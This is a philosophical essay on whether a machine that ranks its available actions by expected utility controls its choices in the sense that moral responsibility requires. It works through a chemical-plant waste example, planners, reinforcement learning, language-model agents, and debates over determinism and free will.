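# Whether a machine controls its choices by ranking its available actions

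## The argument that ranking is control, and what control means

An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it had sufficient control over choosing and doing it. Philosophers call this requirement the control condition. Ordinary adults usually meet it. Many people think companies can meet it too, and when a company dumps chemical waste in a river to save money, they blame the company itself as well as its staff. Whether a decision-making machine could meet the condition is a newer question, and one way to answer it starts from the case of companies.

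Simon Courtenage (2023) gives the plainest form of this argument in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, where he compares machines with companies. A company seeking profit considers several courses of action and ranks them by outcome and risk. An intelligent machine, which Courtenage defines as any machine that decides how best to achieve its goal, selects the actions available to it, ranks them by how likely each is to succeed, and chooses the one ranked highest. The two processes appear much the same, so if suitable companies meet the control condition, suitable machines do too.

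Courtenage sets out this argument in order to reject it. He thinks that a goal fixed by designers affects a machine much as hidden manipulation affects a person, and that companies escape the problem through their human members. The philosopher Christian List defends a similar parallel in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He considers a company to be a kind of artificial intelligence already, one that runs on social instead of electronic hardware, so anyone who thinks companies can be responsible should be prepared to say the same of AI systems. He means that this is possible in principle, and grants that the first generation of AI systems came nowhere near responsibility and that pursuing a goal is far from enough for moral agency.

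### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Suitably organised companies have control over their choices.
2. They have it because they can list the options open to them, evaluate those options, choose on the basis of the evaluation, and carry out the choice.
3. Suitably built machines can do these things.
4. Doing the same job is enough for control, whatever it is that does the job.

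Therefore, suitably built machines have control over their choices.

Premise 1 raises the question of whether a company has any control of its own. People do hold companies responsible, but they might be wrong to, or might do it only because it is useful. Courtenage concedes that corporate responsibility looks like a practice resting on consensus, and he knows of no way to verify it. List, who believes in corporate responsibility, warns against inferring it merely from the fact that no human is to blame for some harm. No human may be to blame for the enormous damage a hurricane does, but it does not follow that the hurricane is. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä reject the premise in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that a company can act only through its members, who keep control of their own parts in what it does, so the ultimate responsibility lies with them.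 If they are right, machines might still have control, but the example of companies would be no reason to think so.

The argument depends heavily on how one reads premise 2. Courtenage writes that a company *must* be able to bring its options before itself, evaluate them, choose and execute, and must do so in a way that does not reduce solely to its human members. That makes these steps necessary for control, but the conclusion follows only if they are also sufficient. This leaves open whether the steps themselves give a company its control, or whether they do so only because of something else that companies have and machines lack, such as people.

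The worry about premise 3 is its wording. Software does something that engineers describe as listing options and picking the best. It is a further question whether the software faces real alternatives, and whether the ranking produces the action. The same description could also be true of a company and a machine in rather different senses.

Premise 4 expresses functionalism, the view that what makes something a decision or a belief is the role it plays, not what it is made of. List relies on this view when he says that agency can exist in biological, electronic or social hardware. Some critics object that playing the right role is not enough, because only a conscious being is fit for blame. Courtenage replies that consciousness is neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. Young children and people with dementia are conscious, yet we do not normally hold them responsible. Nobody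 believes that a company has experiences, yet customers boycott companies and courts punish them. The first point is sound but does not address the critics' claim that consciousness is necessary. The second does address it, but relies on premise 1, so it will not persuade a critic who thinks that blaming a company is a loose way of blaming people.

### The conditions of moral responsibility

By Courtenage's definition, people are morally responsible for an event when it belongs to their agency in a way that opens them to praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from duties, such as a lawyer's responsibilities to a client, and from mere causation, as when a storm is responsible for a fallen tree.

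Courtenage lists three conditions for it. The control condition requires that the action would not have happened without the person freely choosing it and being able to carry it out. Someone deciding whether to spend money on a present or on themselves meets this condition, provided that both options are really available and nobody is unduly influencing them. The intentionality condition requires that the person aimed at the action. Tipping coffee onto an expensive carpet on purpose meets it, but spilling the coffee because somebody bumped into you does not. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what would follow, knew that it was a harm, and had the concept of harm. A small child can act freely and on purpose without meeting the knowledge condition.

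Philosophers usually say that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these the control condition, or freedom condition, and the epistemic condition. Most philosophers keep the two apart, though the *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record that a few treat knowledge as a component of control. On that minority view, a decision-maker that is badly mistaken about what its options would do might fall short on control as well as on knowledge, however carefully it ranked those options.

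List also sets three conditions for responsibility. The first is moral agency, the capacity to judge which of one's choices are right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgments. The second is knowledge, meaning reasonable access to the information those judgments require. The third is control, which he states briefly as "the control required for choosing between its options". He has no separate condition of intentionality, because he treats a moral agent as an intentional agent with something added. The main difference from Courtenage is that Courtenage puts the grasp of harm under knowledge, while List makes moral judgment a separate condition. Both formally leave moral understanding outside control. A machine could therefore meet the control condition on either account and still not be responsible for anything, because the argument from ranking, even if it succeeds completely,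 establishes only one of the three conditions.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) later expands on that brief clause about control. It gives three requirements for free will: an entity must be an intentional agent, have alternative possibilities, and have intentional states that make the causal difference to what it does. Neuroscience News reported that Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, has since applied these requirements to generative AI and found that it meets all three. The requirements involve more than ranking, because a system could rank its options perfectly while something else drove its behaviour. On this account, such a system would lack control.

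### Four things that are not control

A hammer can cause a nail to sink into wood, but, as Courtenage says, it exercises no control over that outcome. Likewise, the fact that a machine caused an outcome, even a terrible one, is no evidence that it had control in the relevant sense.

Intending is harder to distinguish from control. Some theorists of company agency define an agent as something whose intentions bring about its actions, which builds control into intention from the start. Courtenage thinks this does little harm when the subject is adult human beings, who normally have the capacity for control and usually lose it for a visible reason, such as a threat or an addiction. We can't assume that a company or a machine has that capacity. A person who acts on a desire that someone secretly planted in their mind wants and intends the action, but is still not in control. Intentional agency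 also requires little. List requires a system to represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on the two together, and many animals and robots meet those conditions. Evidence that a system plans in pursuit of a goal is therefore evidence of intentional agency, but a separate argument is needed to show that the system has control.

Hakli and Mäkelä write that researchers in AI and robotics call a system autonomous when it can perceive its environment, learn from experience and act without an outside operator. Philosophers usually mean something closer to self-government, the capacity to choose one's own goals and act freely. One definition they quote, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, defines autonomy in terms of reflecting critically on one's first-order desires and either identifying with them or changing them. A self-driving car is autonomous in the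 engineer's sense whenever it drives itself, even if it has never reconsidered its destination.

By the engineer's standard, a robot that runs for months without supervision is *more* autonomous than any company, because a company can do nothing unless a person acts for it. Hakli and Mäkelä notice this, as does List. List takes the independence of AI systems as a sign that they can be agents distinct from their makers, while Hakli and Mäkelä deny that it gives robots the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. A more recent critique of List, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly separates functional autonomy, on a first level, from strong free will on a second and moral responsibility on a third. According to the critique, strong free will requires an ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which in turn requires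 consciousness and emotions that current AI systems do not have.

Much public discussion of AI and control is about whether people can steer a system or switch it off, which is a separate question from whether the system controls its own choices. A manager can overrule an employee at any moment, yet the employee still controls his or her own choices. The absence of outside control doesn't imply self-control either, since a lorry rolling downhill with nobody in the cab is under no one's control, including its own. A machine's control over its choices would not excuse its makers. On List's account, the people who design, authorise or operate an AI system are responsible for playing those roles, whatever one concludes about the system.

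### What takes control away

A more practical way to find out what control involves is to look at the excuses people accept. Sleepwalking is among the clearest. List contrasts a planned crime with a harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident. Judges attribute the crime to the person's free will, but not the sleepwalker's harm. This case fits the argument from ranking, because the sleepwalker did not consider any options or settle on one, and that seems a large part of why they were not in control.

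Coercion is a harder case for the argument. Suppose that criminals take a bank employee's family hostage and demand the combination to the vault. Courtenage uses this case to show that someone can be a full intentional agent while a threat constrains his control. The employee sees two options, compares a robbery with the deaths of his family, ranks the robbery as the lesser evil and hands over the combination. He completes every step in premise 2, and does so well. If coercion removes control, then listing, evaluating, choosing and executing are not sufficient for control, and the argument fails as it stands. Its defenders can reply that the employee kept control throughout, and that we excuse him because he chose reasonably in a dreadful situation. That view is defensible, but it requires giving up the position, held by Courtenage and many others, that coercion is a failure of control.

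One kind of addict judges that it would be best to stop but takes the drug anyway, so the ranking does not determine the action. In another kind, the craving shapes the ranking itself, so taking the drug comes out on top and the addict does what he or she most wants. List treats compulsion, like intoxication, as a failure of one or more of his requirements, and the first kind of addict easily fits that description. The second kind is a harder case for the idea that ranking is control, because the procedure works as it should. The fault, if there is one, lies in the objective that the procedure serves and in how the addict came to have it.

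### Determinism and the standard for control

All of this goes back to an old dispute about determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix every event, including choices. Compatibilists hold that people can choose freely and be responsible even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. Some are libertarians (unrelated to the political movement), who think that we have free will and that some choices are therefore not fixed in advance. Others are sceptics, who think that we have no free will. List reports that almost 60% of respondents in a survey of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. The results page for that 2020 survey, PhilPapers' *Free will*, gives 59.16% of 1,758 respondents for compatibilism, 18.83% for libertarianism and 11.21% for no free will, including people who only lean towards a view. The survey question did not mention machines.

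The dispute matters here because many programs are deterministic, producing the same ranking and action whenever the state and input are the same. A libertarian may reject the argument for that reason alone. A sceptic will reject premise 1 as well, since companies and the people in them are in no better position than the machine. The argument remains open only for a compatibilist, and compatibilism removes only the objection from determinism. No compatibilist thinks that a thermostat, which is as deterministic as a chess program, deserves blame for a cold room.

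No human being would have control if it required being able to break the laws of nature or having shaped everything that shaped one's character. List observes that judges require neither when they decide whether someone acted freely. They ask whether the person had the ordinary competence of an adult who is awake, sober and not acting under compulsion. A test for machines should be one that such an adult would pass and the sleepwalker would fail.

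## How a machine ranks its available actions

The procedure in the argument from ranking comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose rationally when you don't know what will happen. A machine that follows this procedure forms an option set, then predicts the possible outcomes of each option and how probable each outcome is. It scores the outcomes by its objective, combines the scores into one number for each option, and carries out the option with the best number.

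A chemical plant might let a program decide how to get rid of a batch of waste. The program has three options. Treating the waste costs 4 million, and nothing can go wrong. Storing it costs 1 million, but there is a 10% chance of a leak that would cost another 20 million. Discharging it into the river costs nothing, but there is a 20% chance of a 10 million fine.

### From options to a ranking

The option set contains only the actions that the program represents. If nobody has entered a recycling firm across the road into the program, recycling can't rank first, however good it would be. Designers can also add options other than ways of doing the job. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) mentions abstention, where the machine doesn't act and perhaps hands the decision to a person, and "safe" actions, which give a predictable result whatever the true situation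 is. For the plant, treatment is a safe action, and asking the manager would be a form of abstention.

The next step is to list each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Storage leads either to a tank that holds, at a total cost of 1, or to a leak, at a total cost of 21. The probabilities of 90% and 10% might come from records of past leaks, an engineer's estimate or a learned model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read a phrase like "the probability of a fine given discharge". Evidential decision theorists mean the ordinary conditional probability, which reflects how fines and discharges are correlated, while causal decision theorists mean how likely discharging is to cause a fine. The two usually agree, but they could differ at a plant where past managers discharged waste only when they knew the inspectors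 were away. Fines would rarely have followed, and a program that copied its probabilities from the plant's records would underestimate the risk of a fine on an ordinary day.

The program then gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is by the objective. Here the utility is the cost with a minus sign. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the case of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. This person prefers being dry without an umbrella to being dry with one, and likes being wet least. If those outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has a higher expected utility than leaving it at home, 5 to 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home is better, 4.4 to 4, although the order of the outcomes is the same. Whoever writes the objective therefore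 has to decide *how much* worse one outcome is than another.

The expected utility of an action combines all of this:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes s of P(s given a) × U(s)

In words, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the machine takes action a, and add up the results. For the plant:

- EU(treat) = 1 × (−4) = −4
- EU(store) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−21) = −3
- EU(discharge) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2

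Discharge has the lowest expected cost, so the program pours the waste into the river.

The ranking can be right even when the probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. The expected cost of discharge reaches that of storage only when the chance of a fine reaches 30%, so a program that believed 20% when the truth was 29% would still pick the right option by its own objective. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) give a similar case from software testing in *Bellman Language Models*, where a program must respond to a failed test that may reflect a real fault or a fluke. Ignoring the failure loses two hours of a developer's time if the fault is real, undoing the latest change loses one hour if it isn't, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes either way. Ignoring is best while the chance of a real fault is below 12.5%, undoing is best above 75%, and asking is best in between, so a program that estimated 30%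 when the truth was 50% would still choose correctly.

The last step is to act on the ranking, and machines don't always take the top option. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) lists agents that take the highest score, agents that draw at random with better scores more likely, and agents that let several evaluators vote. The random draw usually uses a function called softmax, which makes each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. With the plant's expected utilities as scores, the program would discharge the waste 67% of the time, store it 24% and treat it 9%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) counts agents that choose this way as close to maximising expected utility, and their behaviour still loosely follows the ranking.

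*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) assumes that an agent must be able to model the world, use the model to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, instead treat assigning expected values to behaviours as one of several capacities that an agent can have to varying degrees, and they allow an agent to select its behaviour by other criteria. Their view seems better, since many systems that people now call agents would probably not meet the first paper's requirements.

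### Likelihood of success is a different ranking

Courtenage's machine ranks actions by likelihood of success, while his company ranks them by outcome and risk. These rankings can disagree completely. Suppose the program's goal is to get rid of the waste for no more than 5. Treatment is certain to achieve this, storage has a 90% chance and discharge has an 80% chance. The machine therefore ranks treatment first and discharge last, which is the reverse of the ranking by expected cost. With a budget of 3, storage comes first, and with a budget of zero, only discharge has any chance of success.

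Likelihood of success leaves out how bad a failure would be and how good a success would be. Once the plant is over budget, a fine of 10 and a fine of 1,000 count the same. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) uses the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The centre should choose the first if success means saving somebody, but the second if the objective is the number of lives saved, because the expected number is 1.5 rather than 1.

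Ranking actions by probability of success is equivalent to ranking them by expected utility only when the goal is all-or-nothing. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an action's expected utility equals its probability of success. The difference between the rankings doesn't undermine Courtenage's parallel, because engineers can build machines that use either one. But a machine of the kind he describes would not weigh risk as his company does, so the comparison works better if the machine ranks by expected utility.

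### Changing the objective and the rule for risk

The plant's objective so far includes only what the plant pays, so harm to the river counts only through the fine. Now suppose the owners price damage to the river at 5. Discharge is certain to cause this damage, so its expected cost rises by 5. Storage causes it only if the tank leaks, which has a probability of 10%, so its expected cost rises by 0.5. The expected costs are now 4 for treatment, 3.5 for storage and 7 for discharge, so storage ranks first.

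Suppose the owners also bar any option with a 5% or greater chance of losing more than 18. This rule excludes storage, which has a 10% chance of losing 26 (1 for storing the waste, 20 for the leak and 5 for the river). Discharge is still allowed because it can't lose more than 15, but the machine ranks treatment first because its expected loss is lower than discharge's 7.

| Expected cost | Treat | Store | Discharge | Winner |
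|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 4 | 3 | 2 | Discharge |
| River damage priced at 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 7 | Storage |
| River damage priced at 5, large losses barred | 4 | barred | 7 | Treatment |

The procedure is the same in every row, and only a price and a limit change. Someone who saw only the three decisions might think that the program had come to care about the river and then grown cautious. The limit alone would not have protected the river. Without the price on river damage, the limit excludes storage, but discharge still beats treatment by 2 to 4, because the limit guards against large losses to the plant and not against harm.

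In the customer-service and programming systems that Vatsa and Eiers built, whoever deploys the system picks the unit of cost, such as customers' time, money or computing. Vatsa and Eiers point out that changing the unit changes the policy, even when the probabilities stay the same.

A limit on large losses is a crude way to handle risk, and most machines don't have one. According to Thoma, the standard approach in AI is to write an objective function, then program or train the machine to maximise the function's expected value. She cites a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a rational agent as one that picks the action expected to score best on its performance measure, given what it has observed and what it already knows. Maximising expected value makes the machine risk-neutral about its objective, so it ranks a certain score of 10 and an even chance of 0 or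 20 equally.

People are often more cautious than that, and two different reasons might explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates them with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. One of them can't tolerate a second cup, which expected utility theory can represent by giving that cup a lower utility. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but dislikes gambling with a guaranteed cup. The theory has difficulty accounting for this preference because the caution is about the gamble rather than the coffee.

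The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can account for that caution. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. A cautious decision-maker might square the probability. When the river is included, the worst outcome of storage is a loss of 26, with a 90% chance of an outcome that is better by 25. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so storage scores −26 + 0.81 × 25 = −5.75, compared with −3.5 under ordinary expected utility. Discharge scores −8.6 by the same method, and treatment stays at −4 because its outcome is certain. Treatment again ranks first, this time without any option being barred. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational, and whose attitude to risk a machine should have is a separate question.

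### Planners that search ahead

A planner uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions before it takes one. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. A person gives the robot a picture of the result they want, such as an object in a new place. The robot's software predicts the result of each action in a set of candidates, rates each one by how closely its predicted result matches the picture, and carries out the top-rated next action. It then looks at the scene again and makes a new plan. In Meta's tests, the robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings with success rates of 65% to 80%.

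The software generates sequences of arm movements at random, keeps those with the best ratings, draws new ones around them, and repeats this several times before it settles on a movement. The objective comes from people, since the user supplies the picture and the engineers chose the measure of closeness. The robot doesn't calculate expected utility, because its model predicts a single result for each sequence and assigns no probabilities to outcomes. It does rank its actions, about as literally as any machine could, although the final movement is an average over the best candidates and may not be identical to any that the software rated.

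A program can also do its ranking in advance. Vatsa and Eiers built a controller for a simulated telephone helpdesk, where customers can't send picture messages because of one or more faults. The controller's options, which include 14 checks, come from the helpdesk's own guide. The probabilities come from counts of past cases. For example, customers were abroad with roaming switched off in 750 of 1,013 cases, or 74%. The objective is to use as few of the customer's turns in the conversation as possible. Within each stage of the guide, the controller makes the check with the highest chance of finding a fault per turn. A solver computes this order once, before any conversation starts, and the controller then only looks up the next move.

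The controller looks up an old ranking, so whether the machine ranks its actions depends on whether one counts the solver as part of the machine. If the solver is part of it, the machine acts on its own evaluation, like a shopkeeper who follows a list that she drew up last week. Otherwise, the controller just follows instructions, like someone who follows a list that he found in a drawer, even if he does exactly what the shopkeeper does.

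### Systems that learn action values from reward

A machine can also estimate what its actions are worth by trying them. After each attempt, it receives a reward or a cost and adjusts its estimate for that action in that situation. Engineers call this estimate an action value. Vatsa and Eiers define an action's value as the least expected cost of finishing the task after taking it, so the value covers later steps as well as the next one.

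Suppose the plant's program starts with an estimate of 0 for the cost of discharging a batch, and after each discharge moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the cost that followed. A fine of 10 raises the estimate from 0 to 1. If the next discharge brings no fine, the estimate falls to 0.9. After many batches it fluctuates around 2, the figure that the calculation gave. The program combines probability and cost in this one number, and never represents the 20% chance or the fine of 10 separately.

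This makes the ranking harder to change. When the owners put a price on river damage, a planner can recalculate at once, but this program has to learn new values from new experience. The limit on large losses is even harder to apply, because an average cost of 3 could come from a certain cost of 3 or from a small chance of a disaster. The program also has to store some waste, and some of it has to leak, before the program can learn what storage costs. Chai and Railton note that simulators help with this, because a machine can learn in them by trial and error with less risk of harm.

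Games are the best-known success of learning from reward. Chai and Railton describe how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, played large numbers of games against itself and tracked wins and losses to learn which moves maximise long-term reward. Its successor AlphaZero reached championship level at chess and Go without learning from human games. The rules determine which moves are available, and the designers set winning as the objective, but the program learns the values of positions and moves from its own play, not from its designers. AlphaZero also searches ahead from the current position, so it is a planner too.

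Some systems that learn from reward compare the values they have learned for their actions and take the action with the highest value. These systems literally rank their actions, but by a summary of past results rather than a prediction of what will happen this time. In other systems, a reward only makes the actions that led to it more likely in future. Such a system can end up behaving exactly as if it ranked its actions, but it acts on learned tendencies alone, without an estimate of what any action is worth.

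### Language-model agents

Most systems that people now call AI agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Chai and Railton give the example of someone asking an agent to buy a cinema ticket. The agent checks what is showing, reads reviews, considers what the person has liked before, and buys the ticket.

The underlying model does all this by producing text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Keshet (2026) explains in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks one. The rule can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random from the whole distribution, from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, or from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold. A setting called temperature controls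 how random the draw is. Keshet denies that any of this amounts to choosing.

These probabilities differ from the ones in an expected utility calculation, though the two are easy to confuse. If a language-model agent ran the chemical plant, it might be 85% likely to write "discharge" at the point where it names its decision. That figure would be the probability of a word, given the text so far and the model's training. It would not be the chance of avoiding a fine or a measure of how well discharging serves the owners' goal. Softmax computes this probability, as it did for the random draw from the plant's ranking, but the scores it uses here are not expected utilities.

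A model's word probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This stage involves no sampling, but developers usually add another in which the model samples whole answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is therefore true only of the first stage. An agent's options come partly from the tools its developers have connected and partly from whatever it writes. Its objective comes from the user's request, the developer's instructions and habits learned in training, which may not combine into a single scoring rule.

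Such an agent can still write out a ranking. When asked about the waste, it may list the three options, calculate their expected costs as 4, 3 and 2, and conclude that discharge is best. This text contains every step of the procedure. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the written comparison can affect the decision. Whether it does is an empirical question about each system.

When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, there is less sign of a ranking, at least in small models. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then gave the models the same evidence, along with the penalty for each kind of mistake, and asked them to act. In one case, the penalty was 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing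 to prevent a dropout, so it was best to step in if the chance of dropping out was above 100/1,100, or about 9%. Models that answered directly contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of their decisions. When the prompt asked them to work through the payoffs in writing first, that rate fell to 5% to 8% for three of the larger models.

Yamin and colleagues also withheld some of the costs. A program that calculates expected utility can't give an answer with a number missing, but when the models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. These models were small enough to run on local hardware. The researchers report that the most advanced models are imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers.

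Even a very capable agent may not be ranking its options. Vatsa and Eiers ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the telephone helpdesk, and it solved 96% of the tasks. Yet it typically made seven other checks before asking whether the customer was travelling, the question that uncovers the most common fault, and it asked early about faults that never occur. An agent that makes every check will solve most cases in almost any order, so a high success rate is weak evidence that it ranks its actions. In a simulated coding task, the same researchers asked a language model to estimate the relevant probabilities and passed the estimates to a solver. The solver's decisions were as good as with the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it chose for itself, so it had the information that a ranking needs and didn't make full use of it.

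Developers can add a literal ranking to a language-model agent. Some have the model generate several candidate answers or plans and then select among them, typically by likelihood, consistency or an external scoring procedure, according to Keshet. Vatsa and Eiers let their controller make the routine decisions and call the language model only when the controller doesn't recognise the situation or can't supply the words. With this arrangement, a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 96% of the helpdesk tasks, up from 29%. The combined system literally ranks its actions, but an ordinary algorithm does the ranking, and the language model mostly handles the conversation.

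## Whether taking the top-ranked action is a choice between real alternatives

A chemical plant's program might list three ways to get rid of waste, score them and discharge the waste because that option scored best. It may still be doubtful whether the program chose anything. Engineers say that a word processor "chooses" where to break a line without meaning that it makes a decision. And given its figures, the plant's program was always going to discharge the waste, so it is unclear in what sense the other two options were open to it.

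### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a test for which systems are agents. He distinguished the physical stance, which explains a system by its physical make-up and the laws of nature, from the intentional stance, which assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what serves those desires. The intentional stance works well on the plant's program. Someone who knows its objective and its estimates can predict, without reading any code, that it will discharge the waste and that it will switch to storage if a fine becomes likely enough. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that people can usefully and extensively predict in this way.

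This seems to make agency depend on what an observer finds useful. List keeps the test but treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. He applies the same method to free will as a whole, asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent with alternatives and with control over its actions.

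Keshet objects that the intentional stance explains only how we predict a system, and that treating something as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to it. This objection is strong against Dennett's definition but weaker against List, who can agree that prediction proves nothing and still ask why the explanation works so well if there is no agent.

Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that we should think of their agency as a collaboration that humans start and supervise. In reply, List argues that a system may be a chooser only while it is working, like an animal whose agency is dormant during hibernation. List seems right, since an employee who waits for instructions still decides how to carry them out.

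### The chess computer

List's test case is a chess computer that considers every legal move and plays the one that scores best on an objective function. Described this way, it is a simple chooser and seems like something that could have free will. List finds that counterintuitive, because the computer can also be described as a rule that maps each board position to the next. That description includes no options or choice, and it seems to explain the play equally well. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical explanation is enough to explain what it does.

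He solves this by ascribing free will to a system only when viewing it as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. By this test, human beings have free will, but the chess computer and the thermostat do not. An AI system would also have it if it were so complex that explaining it without referring to beliefs and goals became infeasible in practice.

The chess computer may come closer to passing List's test than he allows. We can refer to a rule that takes each position to the next, but nobody could write it out move by move, because there are too many positions. In practice we would state it as "play the move with the best score", and List concedes in a footnote that this arguably doesn't eliminate the choice at all. If determinism is true, there is also a rule that takes each state of a person and their surroundings to the next. On List's test, the difference between a person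 and a chess computer therefore depends heavily on how practical it is to explain their behavior without mentioning choice.

It is odd for complexity to matter this much. A storm is too complex to predict molecule by molecule, but attributing goals to it doesn't improve the forecast, so the explanation in terms of goals also has to succeed. Even then, the result seems to depend on who is doing the explaining. McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, describes three observers of a chess program. Superhuman Martians calculate its next move from the electronics, someone with less computing power runs a copy of the program on another machine, and a human player can only predict that it will avoid disastrous moves. Yet whether the program chooses surely can't vary from one observer to another. List can agree, since he treats explanations only as evidence, but then a convenient mechanical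 explanation of a small program removes one reason to think that it chooses without showing that it doesn't.

McCarthy would instead look at how the program chooses its moves. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2005) compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One works out where each available move would lead and picks the best. The other makes exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table. Only the first has what McCarthy calls simple deterministic free will, which he takes to be the most basic part of human free will. Unlike Dennett, he thinks it needn't be complex.

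McCarthy's account still uses complexity, as evidence that a program compares its options. A table can hold a move for every position in noughts and crosses but not in chess, so a program that plays a full game of chess well must be comparing moves. This seems a better use of complexity than List's, because it explains why complexity should matter. McCarthy's account also implies that the telephone helpdesk controller only reacts, because it looks up a ranking that the solver computed in advance by comparing the options.

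But his account can't fully explain responsibility. McCarthy observes that much human action is a direct reaction to the situation, and that people often practise a skill so that they no longer need to compare consequences. Yet we still blame a trained driver for a careless reflex. He also says that praise and blame require more structure than his simple free will contains. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also objects to List that calling a system's functional autonomy free will lets developers say that the system decided and they didn't. That danger is real and is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that List is wrong.

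### Possible at which level?

Suppose the plant's program counts as a chooser. If it is deterministic, its exact physical state allows only one next action. This seems to be a problem for List, who, unlike some compatibilists, thinks free will requires alternatives. He replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. At the level of the electronics, an action is possible if it is consistent with the exact physical state. At the level of agency, it is possible if it is consistent with the agent's beliefs, goals and other such states. Many different physical states could realise those same beliefs and goals, so an action can be possible for the agent even if the exact physical state rules it out.

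Two copies of the version of the plant's program that draws its action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, could have the same estimates and objective and differ only in the number that starts their random-number generators. One copy might discharge the waste while the other stores it. Each copy's exact state, which includes that number, allows only one action. But as agents the copies are in the same state and act differently, so that state leaves both actions open. List holds that free will belongs to the agent and not to the hardware, so for him the agent's state determines whether the program has real alternatives.

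Under List's distinction between levels, a program that sometimes takes an inferior option has real alternatives, but one that always takes the best option has almost none. Two copies of the second program with the same estimates and the same objective will both discharge the waste, however their circuits differ, because their agent-level state already determines the action. The exception is a tie. If discharge and storage had the same expected cost, something outside the ranking, such as the order in which the options are listed, would have to determine the action.

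A vaguer description of the second program, as one that tries to save money, would make storage possible again, but only by leaving out the figures that rule it out. Similarly, McCarthy's human chess player can't tell which of two sensible moves the program will make. Both moves are possible only in the sense that the player doesn't know enough to rule either out.

People face a version of this problem too. Information Philosopher, a website on the history of the subject, calls it the strongest motive objection. According to this objection, an agent that must always take the alternative with the strongest reasons behind it has no free choice, however many alternatives it thinks of. In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) suspects List of a kind of psychological fatalism because, on MacBride's reading, List's free agents always take the most rational course. Yet if an agent's beliefs and desires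 didn't settle its action, the action would look like a fluke.

In work with Wlodek Rabinowicz that MacBride quotes, List answers that free will requires the ability to act otherwise, but not the ability to act otherwise *with endorsement*. His example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when the Church told him to take back his criticisms. List thinks that Luther could have taken them back, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. This answer suits people better than the optimiser, because people do sometimes betray their values, while a program that always takes its top-ranked option can't act against its ranking unless it malfunctions. But it would be strange to require that a machine be able to do what it ranks as worse before we credit it with control, and the random version of the program can do this only because it is less reliable.

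List has another reply, which doesn't depend on levels. When we explain an action as a choice, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them in light of its goals, and took one on that basis. Political scientists and economists explain votes and purchases this way. Anyone who says that the program discharged the waste because that was cheapest has therefore granted that it had another option. An action can also be predictable and still be a choice. List's friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at every restaurant because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it.

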